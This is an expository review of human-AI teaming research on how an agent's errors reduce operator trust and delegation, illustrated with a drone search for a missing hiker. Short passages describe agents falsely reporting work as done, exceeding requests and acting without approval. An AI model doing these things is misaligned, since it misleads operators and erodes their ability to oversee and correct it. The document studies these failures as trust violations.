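# How an AI teammate's behaviour damages trust and makes operators less willing to delegate

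## Trust, reliance and delegation in human-AI teams

*Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses "human-AI team" to mean at least one person and at least one AI agent that share a goal, have different roles and depend on each other's work. The agent may be a robot, or software that has some freedom in how it does its part of the task. Usually one person, the operator, decides how much of the work to give the agent. Research on that decision began with machines in aviation, industry and the military, and now extends to AI agents that book flights or write code. Much of this research depends on the difference between what an operator thinks of a machine and what the operator lets it do.

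An operator directing the search for a missing hiker might work with a software agent that can fly camera drones and pick out shapes that might be a person. For each stretch of hillside, the operator can let the agent plan the flight, check the images and report back, search the footage personally while the agent marks places worth a second look, or switch the agent off and search alone. The hiker could die if the agent overlooks them, or if the operator turns down good help because the agent made one earlier mistake.

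Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, gave one of the most widely used definitions of trust in machines: "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. An operator who already knew that a hillside was empty would not need to trust the agent searching it, and neither would one with nothing at stake in the search. The word "attitude" places trust in a sequence that Lee and See borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an operator believes that the agent found most of the dummies in a training exercise, feels on balance that it will do well on the north slope, intends to assign it the slope, and does so unless the radio link is down.

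Reliance, the last step in that chain, is the behaviour of acting on an agent's output or leaving a function to it. Delegation is narrower. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a transfer of the authority to carry out a task on someone's behalf. The transfer usually happens before anyone has seen a result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation more broadly, to include the transfer of responsibility and accountability. The first definition suits the search better, because the operator is still accountable for a missed hiker even if the agent flew the drone.

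Trust, reliance and delegation can each change without the others changing. If the agent flies past a red jacket that the operator can plainly see, the operator's trust drops. But with four areas left and forty minutes of daylight, the operator may keep delegating areas to it because nobody else can cover the ground. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a committee of US experts, lists workload, task demands and self-confidence alongside trust as factors that guide what people do. Self-confidence here means the operator's belief that they can manage without the machine.

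Delegation can also fall when trust has not changed. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) describes a supervisor deciding whether to let an employee handle an important account. The supervisor weighs trust in the employee against the perceived risk of the situation, excluding any risk specific to that employee, and hands over the account only if trust is greater. Similarly, an operator who trusts the agent as much as before may still not delegate the next area to it if a second search party is climbing a cliff path there and a low drone could startle someone into a fall.

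A tired operator who searches with the agent's marks may stop looking at the unmarked images. The operator then relies on the agent more, although their trust in it and its authority have not changed. Reliance can also be low despite delegation, as when an operator delegates an area and then watches all the footage again. Mayer and colleagues treat such monitoring as a sign that a person is avoiding the risk that trust would lead them to take.

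In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults who had used AI before about tasks from nine areas of life, such as travel, work and mental health. People who trusted the agent more wanted more automation, as did those who had already used AI for the task or expected to save money. Those who feared that automation would make an activity less fulfilling wanted less. The survey recorded preferences about described scenarios, so it cannot show what respondents would delegate in practice or whether trust caused their preferences. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) draws on an earlier framework covering motivation, difficulty, risk and trust, in which trust had the strongest correlation with what people were willing to delegate. Because people may also keep a task simply because they enjoy it, counting how often they delegate is a limited measure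 of trust, and many studies therefore also use trust scales, which are questionnaires about trust itself.

### What trust rests on

Mayer and colleagues, writing about people in organisations, traced trust in another person to judgements of that person's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular field, and it does not always carry over to others, so a company may trust a brilliant analyst with the figures but not with an important customer. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles which that person finds acceptable, so a colleague who consistently pursues profit at all costs may still lack it.

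A person can meet some of the grounds for trust but not others, and a lack of either goodwill or ability can be enough to undermine trust. For example, if an employee looking for a mentor admits a mistake to a capable and upright senior manager who has no attachment to them, the manager might use it in whatever way helps the company most. A kind manager who does not know how the organisation works could do real damage to the employee's career.

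Lee and See matched each ground with a counterpart for machines.

| Between people | For machines | In the search |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what the automation does and has done | How many of the test dummies the agent finds |
| Integrity | Process: how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation | Whether its way of covering a slope makes sense to the operator |
| Benevolence | Purpose: why its designers built it, and whether this use fits their intent | Whether its makers meant it for finding people or, say, for surveying land |

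The first row fits well, but the other two fit more loosely. An operator who cannot follow an algorithm may trust its process less, even if the algorithm has broken no principle. A conventional machine has no goodwill, so "purpose" refers to its designers' intentions, as far as the operator knows them. Tielman and colleagues consider it an open question whether researchers can separate trust in an agent from trust in the people behind it. They also report Malle and Ullman's simpler division of trust into performance and morality, which is why some papers use the term "moral" trust where others distinguish integrity from benevolence.

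A trust violation occurs when the agent's conduct falls short of what the operator expected and trust drops, and each type is named after one of these grounds. If the agent overlooks the jacket for lack of skill, that is an ability violation. If it reports a gully as searched when no drone went there, the operator will probably see an integrity violation, and if it cuts the flight short to save its maker money, a benevolence violation. The type depends largely on how the operator interprets the event. Mayer and colleagues point out that a manager may attribute an employee's poor result to any of the grounds. Similarly, one operator may blame weak image recognition for the missed jacket, while another suspects that the drone never flew the route it reported.

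Lee and See describe how people infer one basis for trust from another, judging a system's inner workings from its results and its designer's intent from those workings. They conclude from research on trust between people that trust is fairly stable when it has several bases and can be volatile when it has only one. An operator who knows an agent only by its success rate has little other reason to trust it when that rate falls.

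### Calibration

Whether a fall in trust does harm depends on how the person's initial trust compared with what the machine can really do. The match between the two is called calibration. Lee and See give examples of too much trust and too little. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Less trust would have helped the crew, whose error human factors researchers call misuse, and more would have helped the mill operators, whose error they call disuse.

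Suppose that in the search the agent finds seven out of ten test dummies and the operator, working alone, finds six. An operator who expects the agent to find nine will not have anyone recheck its areas. After two misses, the operator expects seven and starts sending a ground party into the woods behind the drones, so the team searches better even though trust has fallen. If the misses had lowered the expectation to four, the operator might have taken every area back, found fewer people and covered less ground. In practice, trust is not measured in the same units as the agent's performance, and Tielman and colleagues question whether it makes sense to compare a questionnaire score with a figure for an agent's trustworthiness at all.

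Trust can also match an agent's average performance but be wrong in nearly every situation. An agent may spot people on open grass but miss them under trees, so a single level of trust would be too low for the grass and too high for the trees. Lee and See use "functional specificity" for trust that follows differences between parts of a system, and "temporal specificity" for trust that follows changes from moment to moment.

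People adjust their trust rather well in simple conditions. In *User Trust Dynamics*, Yu, Conway and colleagues had 21 participants inspect drinking glasses with the help of four simulated quality monitors, which were right 100, 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time. Participants worked with each monitor for 30 trials and rated their trust after every one. By the last five trials, average trust followed accuracy almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.9996. Two features of the study limit what can be concluded from that figure. The researchers rescaled the ratings to each participant's own range, so the result shows that people trusted the better monitors more, but not whether they trusted any of them the right amount. Participants also saw the true state of the glass after each decision, whereas an operator searching a hillside is not told when the agent has missed a hiker.

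Well-calibrated trust does not guarantee good results either. The National Academies note that studies conflict on this. One explanation they offer is that when the person's performance and the machine's rise and fall together, it matters little which of them does the job. It can even be sensible for an operator to rely on an AI that does the task worse than they would, if that frees them for something more important.

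### What the operator brings and what the agent teaches

Two operators who see a drone make the same mistake can end up with different levels of trust in it, partly because they started at different levels. Hoff and Bashir (2015), as summarised by Yu and colleagues, reviewed experiments on automation and distinguished three layers of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which varies with culture, personality and demographic background. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the type of system, the operator's workload and mood, and the risks and benefits the operator sees. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system. Some of it exists before first use, based on the system's reputation or brand, and the rest develops as the operator sees how the system performs.

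The agent's conduct during a mission acts mainly on this last part. The agent's mistakes may cause trust to fall between morning and evening, but so may darkness or a heavier workload. Researchers have to hold such conditions constant before they can attribute the fall to the agent. The part of learned trust that exists before first use is one way experience with one agent can affect trust in the next.

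A person's disposition to trust can have unexpected effects. In an experiment cited by Lee and See, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while people who scored low caught 18.7 per cent. One explanation they suggest is that trusting people adjust their trust to the machine more readily. Research on trust between people also suggests that disposition matters most in ambiguous situations and less as a relationship develops. How far these findings apply to AI is unsettled. *Trust in AI Revisited* finds that the general propensity to trust still plays a role, but describes the frameworks that AI research took from automation research as largely theoretical and insufficiently validated.

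### From advice to action

Autopilots and paper-mill controllers acted on the world long before AI agents, but only within a fixed set of actions. Much of the trust research that followed studied people making decisions with a machine's advice. Wheeler and colleagues see delegating a whole task as different from taking advice, because the system may also plan the work and carry it out. Mittal and colleagues add that people give AI agents short, vague instructions. An operator who tells an agent to search the north slope also leaves it to decide how low to fly, which gullies to skip and when the slope counts as searched.

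Delegation means that an operator finds out about a mistake later. An operator can recheck bad advice on a screen before anyone follows it and it does harm, but by the time they learn that a drone has spent its battery on the wrong valley, the search has already lost an hour.

It also widens the range of things that can go wrong. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and sorted the failures that users described into 23 categories. They excluded cases in which the agent could not do the task, leaving complaints about its conduct, such as exceeding the request, taking serious steps without approval, or falsely claiming to have done something. People choose what to post, so the collection is better evidence of which failures occur than of how often they occur. A success rate would miss many of these failures, since an agent can overstep its authority while completing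 the task.

An operator could guard against all this by checking everything, but then there is little point in delegating. The National Academies likewise observe that when a team works from agreed plans, the agent needs some authority of its own to save the team any work. One user in the Reddit collection watched most of a coding agent's actions and found that the job took several times longer than doing it alone. Many of Wheeler and colleagues' respondents preferred a middle course, in which the AI carries out much of the task and a person stays involved or keeps the final say. In the search, the agent might fly the drones and examine the images, while only the operator could declare an area clear.

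## How a loss of trust is measured

To find out how much trust an operator loses when the agent misses a hiker, a researcher has to measure trust the same way before and after the miss. Many experiments measure it only once, at the end, and compare people who saw the agent do badly with people who saw it do well. This shows the average difference between the groups, but not how far any one person's trust fell. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn et al., 2021) reviews 30 measures, based on what people report, what they do and how their bodies respond. Researchers most often wrote their own questions, often just one about how much the person trusts the system, which makes losses hard to compare across studies.

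### Questionnaires

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used trust questionnaire in 2000. They sorted words that people connect with trust in machines into clusters and based 12 items on them. Five items express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is dependable". In a common version, people answer each item from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). To get a single score, researchers reverse the distrust items, so that a 7 counts as a 1, and average all 12. The loss of trust is the drop in this score, for example from 5.5 before an AI teammate's error to 4.5 after it.

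Scores on the scale vary with how well a system performs. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, gave 270 US adults a short story about a self-driving car, a medical diagnosis app or a virtual assistant that recommends phone plans. Trust in the virtual assistant averaged 5.03 among people who read that its last recommendation had worked out, and 3.38 among those who read that the plan it recommended had poor reception and too little data. The gaps for the car and the medical app were about as large. Each participant read only one version, so the study compared trust between groups and did not measure a loss of trust in any individual.

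It is doubtful that the 12 items in Jian and colleagues' scale belong in one score. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, had 1,485 people observe and rate interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. In their answers, the items formed two groups, one for trust and one for distrust, rather than the single dimension originally proposed. McGrath and colleagues found much the same division, except that "I am wary of the system" belonged partly to both groups.

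A score that combines trust and distrust items can hide which kind of loss has occurred. Suppose an operator discovers that the agent reported a gully as searched when no drone had gone there. The operator still thinks the agent finds people well, so the trust items stay the same while each distrust item rises by 1.4 points, and the combined score falls by 0.58. The score would fall by the same amount if the agent had only missed a jacket, and each trust item had dropped by one point while the distrust items stayed the same.

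The National Academies give another reason to measure distrust separately from trust. When highly reliable automation fails, people's trust scores tend to split into two clusters, so an average loss of 20 points may describe hardly anyone. The committee's working hypothesis is that active suspicion, for instance that someone has hacked the system, is a different state of mind from looking for reasons to trust it.

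Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications on trust in AI alter the questionnaires they borrow, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence", and few check whether the new version still works. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026) describes dropping the item about familiarity from a 12-item scale and using five answer options. A one-point fall is a quarter of the range on a five-point scale and a sixth on a seven-point scale. Kohn and colleagues report that earlier studies found the Jian scale less sensitive than some alternatives and biased towards positive answers.

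Other questionnaires cover different things, and their scores are not interchangeable. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) compared the Jian scale with one by Chancey and colleagues and concluded that the two measure distinct forms of trust. Muir and Moray's items from 1996 mostly concern performance and predictability. In one version, people rate how far they can "count on the automated decision aid to do its job", and in another item they rate "my overall degree of trust". No item covers deception or goodwill, so the false report about the gully might barely lower the score.

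Malle and Ullman designed their 16-item questionnaire to register such a difference. The items are divided between performance trust and moral trust, and people can mark any of them as not applicable to the agent. That option suits machines, since many people would hesitate to call a drone sincere or insincere. But if an operator marks the moral items as not applicable in the morning and answers them only after the false report, there is no earlier score from which to calculate a loss of moral trust.

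Twelve or 16 questions are too many to ask after every event. McGrath and colleagues therefore took three items from the Jian scale and tested this short form in two further studies. It responded to differences in an AI system's trustworthiness and predicted people's intention to follow the system's recommendations in much the same way as the full scale. Three items are enough to track how much trust is lost over a mission, but they make it hard to distinguish suspicion from disappointment.

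### Ratings after every trial

Asking the same question many times shows when trust changes. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) used this method with 75 adults in a memory test. Participants looked at 150 pictures, then spent four minutes writing about famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of 40 trials, they saw two pictures and chose the one they had seen before. An automated aid then recommended the left or right picture, and they made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. They ended each trial by rating their trust in the aid on a slider from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely". The researchers converted the slider's position to a number from 0 to 100.

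The change in trust on trial *i* is the difference between two neighbouring ratings:

Trust adjustment(*i*) = Trust(*i*) − Trust(*i* − 1)

If a participant's rating was 74 after trial 11 and 69 after trial 12, the adjustment for trial 12 is −5. Forty ratings give only 39 adjustments, because nobody rated the aid before the first trial, so the effect of that trial cannot be calculated.

Because the researchers knew who had been right on each trial, they could link every adjustment to an event. They found that the aid's mistakes lowered trust by more than its correct answers raised it. A questionnaire at the end could not have shown this, because very different histories can produce the same overall change. Two operators could both start the search at 70 and finish at 60, even if one's trust slips a little with each area while the other's drops to 30 after the missed jacket and slowly recovers.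 The second operator may have spent much of the afternoon searching alone. Kohn and colleagues describe a proposal to use the area under the trust curve, which adds up trust over the whole session and would be smaller for the second operator.

Pausing a task often to ask for trust ratings can change how people do it, but waiting until the end means relying on their memory. Some researchers only ask whether trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same, which is quicker but doesn't show how much it changed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a single item may miss parts of trust that a longer scale would measure. Kohn and colleagues point to evidence that single items taken from longer scales often predict outcomes as well as the full scales do, but note that the practice is still controversial.

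An operator whose trust rating is already at 90 on a 100-point slider can also lower it by 90 points but raise it by only 10, so when trust is high, a good result can increase the rating only slightly.

### Three instruments, one experience

Yang and colleagues also gave their participants versions of the Jian scale and the Muir and Moray items after the last trial. Each participant had worked with an aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, so we can compare how the three instruments respond to the same differences in reliability. The table gives the average scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

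| Reliability of the aid | Slider after the last trial | Jian scale | Muir and Moray items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56.6 (25.7) | 50.6 (18.0) | 53.3 (16.9) |
| 80% | 73.8 (17.0) | 54.1 (12.1) | 55.9 (12.4) |
| 90% | 81.6 (15.0) | 64.9 (16.7) | 72.1 (13.5) |

All three instruments rank the aids in the same order, but the gaps between them differ. Between the 90 per cent aid and the 70 per cent aid, trust differs by 25 points on the slider, 19 on the Muir and Moray items and 14 on the Jian scale. Between the 80 and 70 per cent aids, the gap is 17 points on the slider but only about three on the two questionnaires. A researcher using only the Jian scale might have concluded that people hardly noticed the extra mistakes.

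People's answers varied more on the slider, so its larger gaps do not necessarily make it the better instrument. Dividing the gap between the best and worst aids by the typical spread within those groups gives about 1.2 for both the slider and the Muir and Moray items, and 0.8 for the Jian scale. The Jian figure is probably lower partly because the scale's items cover integrity, security and harm, which have little to do with an aid that picks one of two pictures. The same items might be the most informative for an agent that could deceive its operator.

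### Behaviour

Operators' actions also give some evidence of their trust. In the search, software could record how often the operator accepts a spot the agent has marked, takes control of a drone, replays footage or assigns the agent another area. Researchers usually convert such records to rates and compare the rates before and after a failure. If the operator accepted nine of the agent's ten verdicts before the missed jacket and six of ten afterwards, the acceptance rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6.

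Accepting an agent's advice can be a misleading measure of trust when the operator would have reached the same verdict alone. If the operator's own answers match the agent's on eight of ten images, only the other two can show whether the advice made a difference. Some researchers ask people for an answer before and after they see the advice, and count only the cases where the first answer differed from the agent's. This gives a cleaner measure but fewer observations per person.

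Overriding and checking an agent are signs of distrust, but how often operators do either also depends on how much trouble it is. Lee and Moray suggested in 1994 that operators prefer manual control but dislike switching between manual and automatic, so someone may leave the agent in charge for a while after losing trust in it. In an experiment that Kohn and colleagues describe, each check took 30 seconds, so participants had to weigh their doubts against the delay. Where checking causes no delay, people with little else to do may check to stay busy.

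Response times are harder still to interpret, because trust can make people either faster or slower. An operator who trusts the agent may accept its advice at once. The same operator may also stop paying attention to a task the agent is handling, and so react slowly when an alarm sounds in it. Kohn and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether trust slows people's reactions in this way.

Delegation is the measure closest to the decision an operator makes when assigning a slope, particularly if the operator has to decide before seeing any result. In the search game in *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (Rezaei Khavas, Perkins and colleagues, 2021), a person and a robot look for targets separately. After each round, the person either adds the robot's score to the team's or discards it, without knowing what it is. In one version, the robot sometimes picks red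 targets, which take 100 points from the team. In the other, it picks pink targets, which take 100 points from the team and give the robot 100 for itself. The team loses the same amount in both versions, so if players discard the score more often in one, they are reacting to what they infer about the robot from its choice of target.

A choice between two options is a coarse measure of trust, however. A player who wants the highest team score should accept whenever they expect the robot's score to be positive, so their expectation could fall from 400 points to 50 without changing the decision. The player also chooses after the robot has finished its work, whereas an operator who assigns a slope to the wrong agent loses battery power and daylight as well.

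In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) recorded delegation during the work. They had 17 US Army aviators manage four simulated tasks at once, in four trials of about five minutes, with automation available for each task. They counted switching the automation on unprompted as delegation, and switching it on after a prompt, which appeared if performance slipped, as compliance. They also measured how long the automation stayed on.

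Whether the aviators delegated depended heavily on the task. Out of 68 opportunities per task, they delegated resource management 59 times and target tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when they reported a heavier workload, so someone who looked only at these figures could easily mistake the effect of workload for a rise in trust.

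High stakes can have the opposite effect, since people tend to rely more on themselves when the risk is high. Lee and Moray proposed that operators use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the job themselves. Suppose both are measured out of 100 and an operator's self-confidence is 60. If trust falls from 90 to 65, the operator keeps delegating, but if it then falls to 55, they stop. Measuring only delegation would miss the first, larger loss and make the second look like a sudden collapse. Kohn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting operators' own reports of trust alongside behavioural measures.

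### Physiological signals

Sensors could in principle track trust continuously without interrupting the operator. Electrodes on the hand measure skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. But people sweat when they are afraid, excited or working hard, so a rise during a search may mean that the agent has missed someone or that the operator has just found a missing person. Ranes and colleagues considered such signals closer to stress than to trust and left them out of their analysis. Kohn and colleagues advise against using skin conductance or variation in heart rate as a main measure of trust until researchers have validated them further.

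Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Studies have found signals of surprise when people watch automation make mistakes. Rezaei Khavas and colleagues cite a comparison of five physiological measures in which EEG was the most reliable for assessing trust. The comparison did not establish which kind of trust EEG reflected, so they planned to test whether people's EEG signals differ when a robot makes a selfish choice rather than a poor one. Surprise alone would not show whether an operator trusts the agent, because an operator who has given up on it may also be surprised when it succeeds.

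Gaze is easier to interpret than the other signals. Eye trackers record how often and how long a person looks at the part of the screen that shows the automation's work, and researchers take more looking as a sign of less trust. Kohn and colleagues recommend gaze more strongly than the other signals, provided that work appears in its own area of the screen.

Evidence that gaze reflects trust is limited. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found an average correlation of −0.31 between stated trust and visual monitoring, so people who trusted automation more tended to watch it less. The average comes from three correlations in two studies, with 35 and six participants. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, a NASA study, also describes findings as scarce. Workload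 can also mask a loss of trust. Patton cites an experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues in which people looked at the automated task less as their workload rose, even though their trust in it fell, so gaze alone would have suggested that their trust had grown.

### How closely stated trust and behaviour agree

Patton also gathered published correlations between people's stated trust and how often they used automation or followed its advice. The average was 0.15, which means that differences in stated trust account for only about 2 per cent of the differences in use. Individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but those extremes came from studies of 18 and six people. Two correlations from a group of 360 were 0.30 and 0.09. The true average may be slightly lower, because one paper reported a significant correlation but gave no figure for a non-significant one. Patton and Wickens (2024), in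 *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also described the correlation across people as "quite low".

Stated trust predicts what people say they will do far better than what they actually do. In the phone-plan stories of McGrath and colleagues, the assistant's past performance and facts about the participants explained 42 per cent of the variation in people's intention to use it. Adding their trust scores raised this to 73 per cent. Each participant reported both trust and intention in the same sitting, about an assistant they never had to use. *Does Trust Even Matter?* (2025) draws a similar contrast for autonomous vehicles. Surveys consistently link trust to the intention to use one, but the study's behavioural evidence suggests a disconnect between trust and actual decisions.

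A loss of trust can make individual operators delegate less even when trust and delegation are only weakly correlated across people. For example, one operator might rate the agent 80 but, being a skilled searcher, give it only five of ten areas, while a less confident operator rates it 60 and gives it eight. After the missed jacket, their ratings fall to 60 and 40, and they delegate three and six areas. Each operator delegates less after losing trust, although the one with more trust delegates less than the other both before and after the miss.

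Experiments that vary an agent's reliability come closer to testing this. Patton found that trust and use generally rose and fell together in these studies, but the papers rarely reported enough to work out how closely. The aviators are an exception, because they used the automation about as much at 70 per cent reliability as at 90 per cent. Their scores on the Jian scale, which they completed after each trial, did not predict delegation, compliance or how long the automation stayed on.

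With only 17 participants, the study could have missed a modest link. The aviators also gave a single set of answers about the automation to cover all four tasks, so their scores could not show whether someone wanted its help with tracking but not with the radio.

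## How a single failure changes trust

In a 1992 experiment summarised by Yang and colleagues, Lee and Moray recorded how two machine faults affected operators' trust. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. Over three days they completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials, rating their trust on a 10-point scale after each one. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slightly while the pumps worked and fell steeply after each fault.

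Lee and Moray used the ratings to build a time-series model, which predicts trust on each trial from trust on the trial before, the plant's output and whether a pump had a fault. A simplified version looks like this:

Trust(*t*) = *c* × Trust(*t* − 1) + *p* × Output(*t*) − *f* × Fault(*t*)

Here *t* is the trial number, Fault(*t*) is 1 if a fault occurred and 0 otherwise, and *c*, *p* and *f* are weights fitted to people's ratings. The first term carries forward part of the previous trial's trust, including part of any loss. If *c* were 0.6 and a fault lowered an operator's trust by two points, the rating would still be 1.2 points lower on the next trial and about 0.7 lower on the one after, even with the pump working again. Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), used a similar simulated plant and also found that faults affected trust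 over several trials.

In this model, a fault can lower trust directly and by reducing output. In the search for the missing hiker, the agent could lower the operator's trust in both ways by crashing a drone, because the operator sees it fail and a slope is left unsearched.

### How long the loss lasts

A single failure can affect trust for much longer than a few trials. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 88 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, such as a valve in the oxygen supply, an automated aid named the cause and made the repair if the student confirmed the diagnosis. Before confirming, students could check the diagnosis against readings from the system.

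Two of the four groups worked with the aid for four half-hour blocks, during which it made 20 correct diagnoses. For one of these groups, the aid also got its first diagnosis wrong. That group's trust fell sharply and was still low after five correct diagnoses, then recovered slowly over the next ten. Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the one mistake.

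The other group saw no mistake until the end of the session. Their trust rose over the first three blocks, but fell slightly below its starting level after one wrong diagnosis at the end of the fourth. The first group also saw a wrong diagnosis at that point, and their trust fell by less than it had after their first one.

The early mistake also made students check the aid's work more thoroughly. They looked at 97.4 per cent of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis, compared with 92.0 per cent in the group that had seen no mistake. This difference lasted all session, even as their trust recovered. The extra checking may have helped them. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of the 44 students who had seen an earlier mistake accepted it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. These figures include the two groups that worked with the aid for only one block.

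A failure can lower trust only if the operator notices it. In an earlier experiment with the same simulation, 11 of the 18 students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had called up every reading that would have shown it was wrong. Manzey and colleagues suspect that these students looked at the readings without taking them in.

### What makes one error cost more than another

These experiments exposed each person to only one or two failures, so they could not show why some failures damage trust more than others. In Yang and colleagues' picture-memory test, the aid gave wrong advice on up to 12 of 40 trials, which provided more failures to compare. Participants answered before and after seeing the advice, and the table shows the average change in their trust afterwards, in points out of 100.

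| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |

Wrong advice lowered trust in the aid by 3.7 to 5.0 points, while right advice raised it by 1.2 to 1.9. When the participant's two answers were the same and only the advice differed, wrong advice changed trust about three times as much as right advice.

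The aid's errors also reduced trust more when the participant's final answer was wrong. Participants whose first answer was right lost 5.0 points of trust if they switched to the aid's wrong answer, but only 3.7 if they kept their own. Yang and colleagues attribute this to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. They find the bias disconcerting because the final result depends partly on the person. Suppose the agent wrongly reports a gully as empty. If the operator sends a ground party there anyway and finds the hiker, they will probably lose less trust in the agent than if they had believed the report, although the agent's mistake is the same. But the experiment can't show that the outcome alone made the difference, because participants who ended with the wrong answer had also followed the aid's advice. Some of the extra loss may come from having relied on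 it and been let down.

The change in trust also depended on whether participants knew the answer themselves. Right advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it corrected a participant's mistake, but by only 1.2 when it agreed with an answer that was already right. Wrong advice seemed to lower trust more when the participant had known the answer, but this difference was small enough to be due to chance.

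The aid's reliability had no detectable effect on the size of these changes. Trust ended lower with the least reliable aid because people saw more errors, and each error reduced trust by about as much as it did with the other aids. But participants' reactions varied widely. The standard deviations for wrong advice were between 4.2 and 4.6 points, about as large as the average losses, so some people lost much more trust than the averages in the table and others lost hardly any.

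In this study, about three correct recommendations made up for an error, compared with about 20 correct diagnoses in the space capsule study. Neither study tested why. The difference may be partly because mistaking one picture for another matters less than misdiagnosing a fault in an oxygen supply, even a simulated one. Participants may also have been less surprised by errors, because Yang and colleagues had told them the aid was imperfect and its errors were common.

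### Trust as a running tally

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model in which trust depends on a running tally of good and bad experiences. It describes a person's trust after each task with a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each value between 0 and 1 is. Two numbers, α and β, determine the curve's shape. We can think of α as the weight of the person's good experiences and β as the weight of the bad ones. The model's prediction is the mean of the curve:

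Predicted trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a weight wˢ to α, and each failure adds a weight wᶠ to β. The starting values of α and β represent what the person thought of the agent before the first task. The starting values and weights differ from person to person, and Guo and Yang estimate them from each person's ratings.

Suppose two operators both start the day with a trust of 0.80 in the search agent. For both, wˢ is 1 and wᶠ is 3, so a failure counts three times as much as a success. The first has little experience of the agent, with α at 8 and β at 2. The second has worked with it for months, with α at 80 and β at 20. Then the agent misses a dummy in a training exercise.

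| | Operator with little experience | Operator with long experience |
|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.80 | 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.80 |
| After one failure | 8 / (8 + 5) = 0.62 | 80 / (80 + 23) = 0.78 |
| After 12 successes | 20 / (20 + 5) = 0.80 | 92 / (92 + 23) = 0.80 |

The same mistake lowers the first operator's trust by 18 points out of 100 and the second operator's by only two, but both need 12 successes to recover because each success raises the second operator's trust by less. The first operator regains trust faster early on, with the first four successes restoring nearly half of the loss and the next eight restoring the rest.

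The number of successes needed to undo a failure is (wᶠ / wˢ) × (α / β), where α and β are the values before the failure. This number depends on how much the operator trusted the agent, but not on how long they had worked with it. With the weights above, an operator needs three successes if their trust was 0.50 and 27 if it was 0.90. The students in Manzey and colleagues' experiment had fairly high trust in the aid after their training, which may be another reason why they took so long to recover.

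In this model, a failure can lower trust more than a success raises it, even if the person gives both the same weight. Suppose wˢ and wᶠ are both 1 for the operator with little experience. A success then raises trust from 0.80 to 0.82, but a failure lowers it to 0.73, a change four times as large. This happens because someone who already trusts the agent learns little from another success. The larger changes in ratings after failures in these experiments therefore do not by themselves show that people treat machines unfairly.

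The relative weight of failures and successes differs between studies. Most of Guo and Yang's participants gave more weight to failures than to successes. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, fitted the same model to 130 people working with a less reliable threat detector. The largest group they identified gave more weight on average to successes (2.21) than to failures (1.88).

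The weights also determine where trust settles in the long run. If an agent succeeds with probability *r* on every task, trust approaches

*r*wˢ / (*r*wˢ + (1 − *r*)wᶠ)

If successes and failures carry equal weight, trust settles at *r*, which is 0.90 for an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time. If failures count three times as much, trust in the same agent settles at 0.75. On this account, an operator who keeps giving extra weight to failures will continue to trust the agent less than its record justifies, however many tasks they watch it do.

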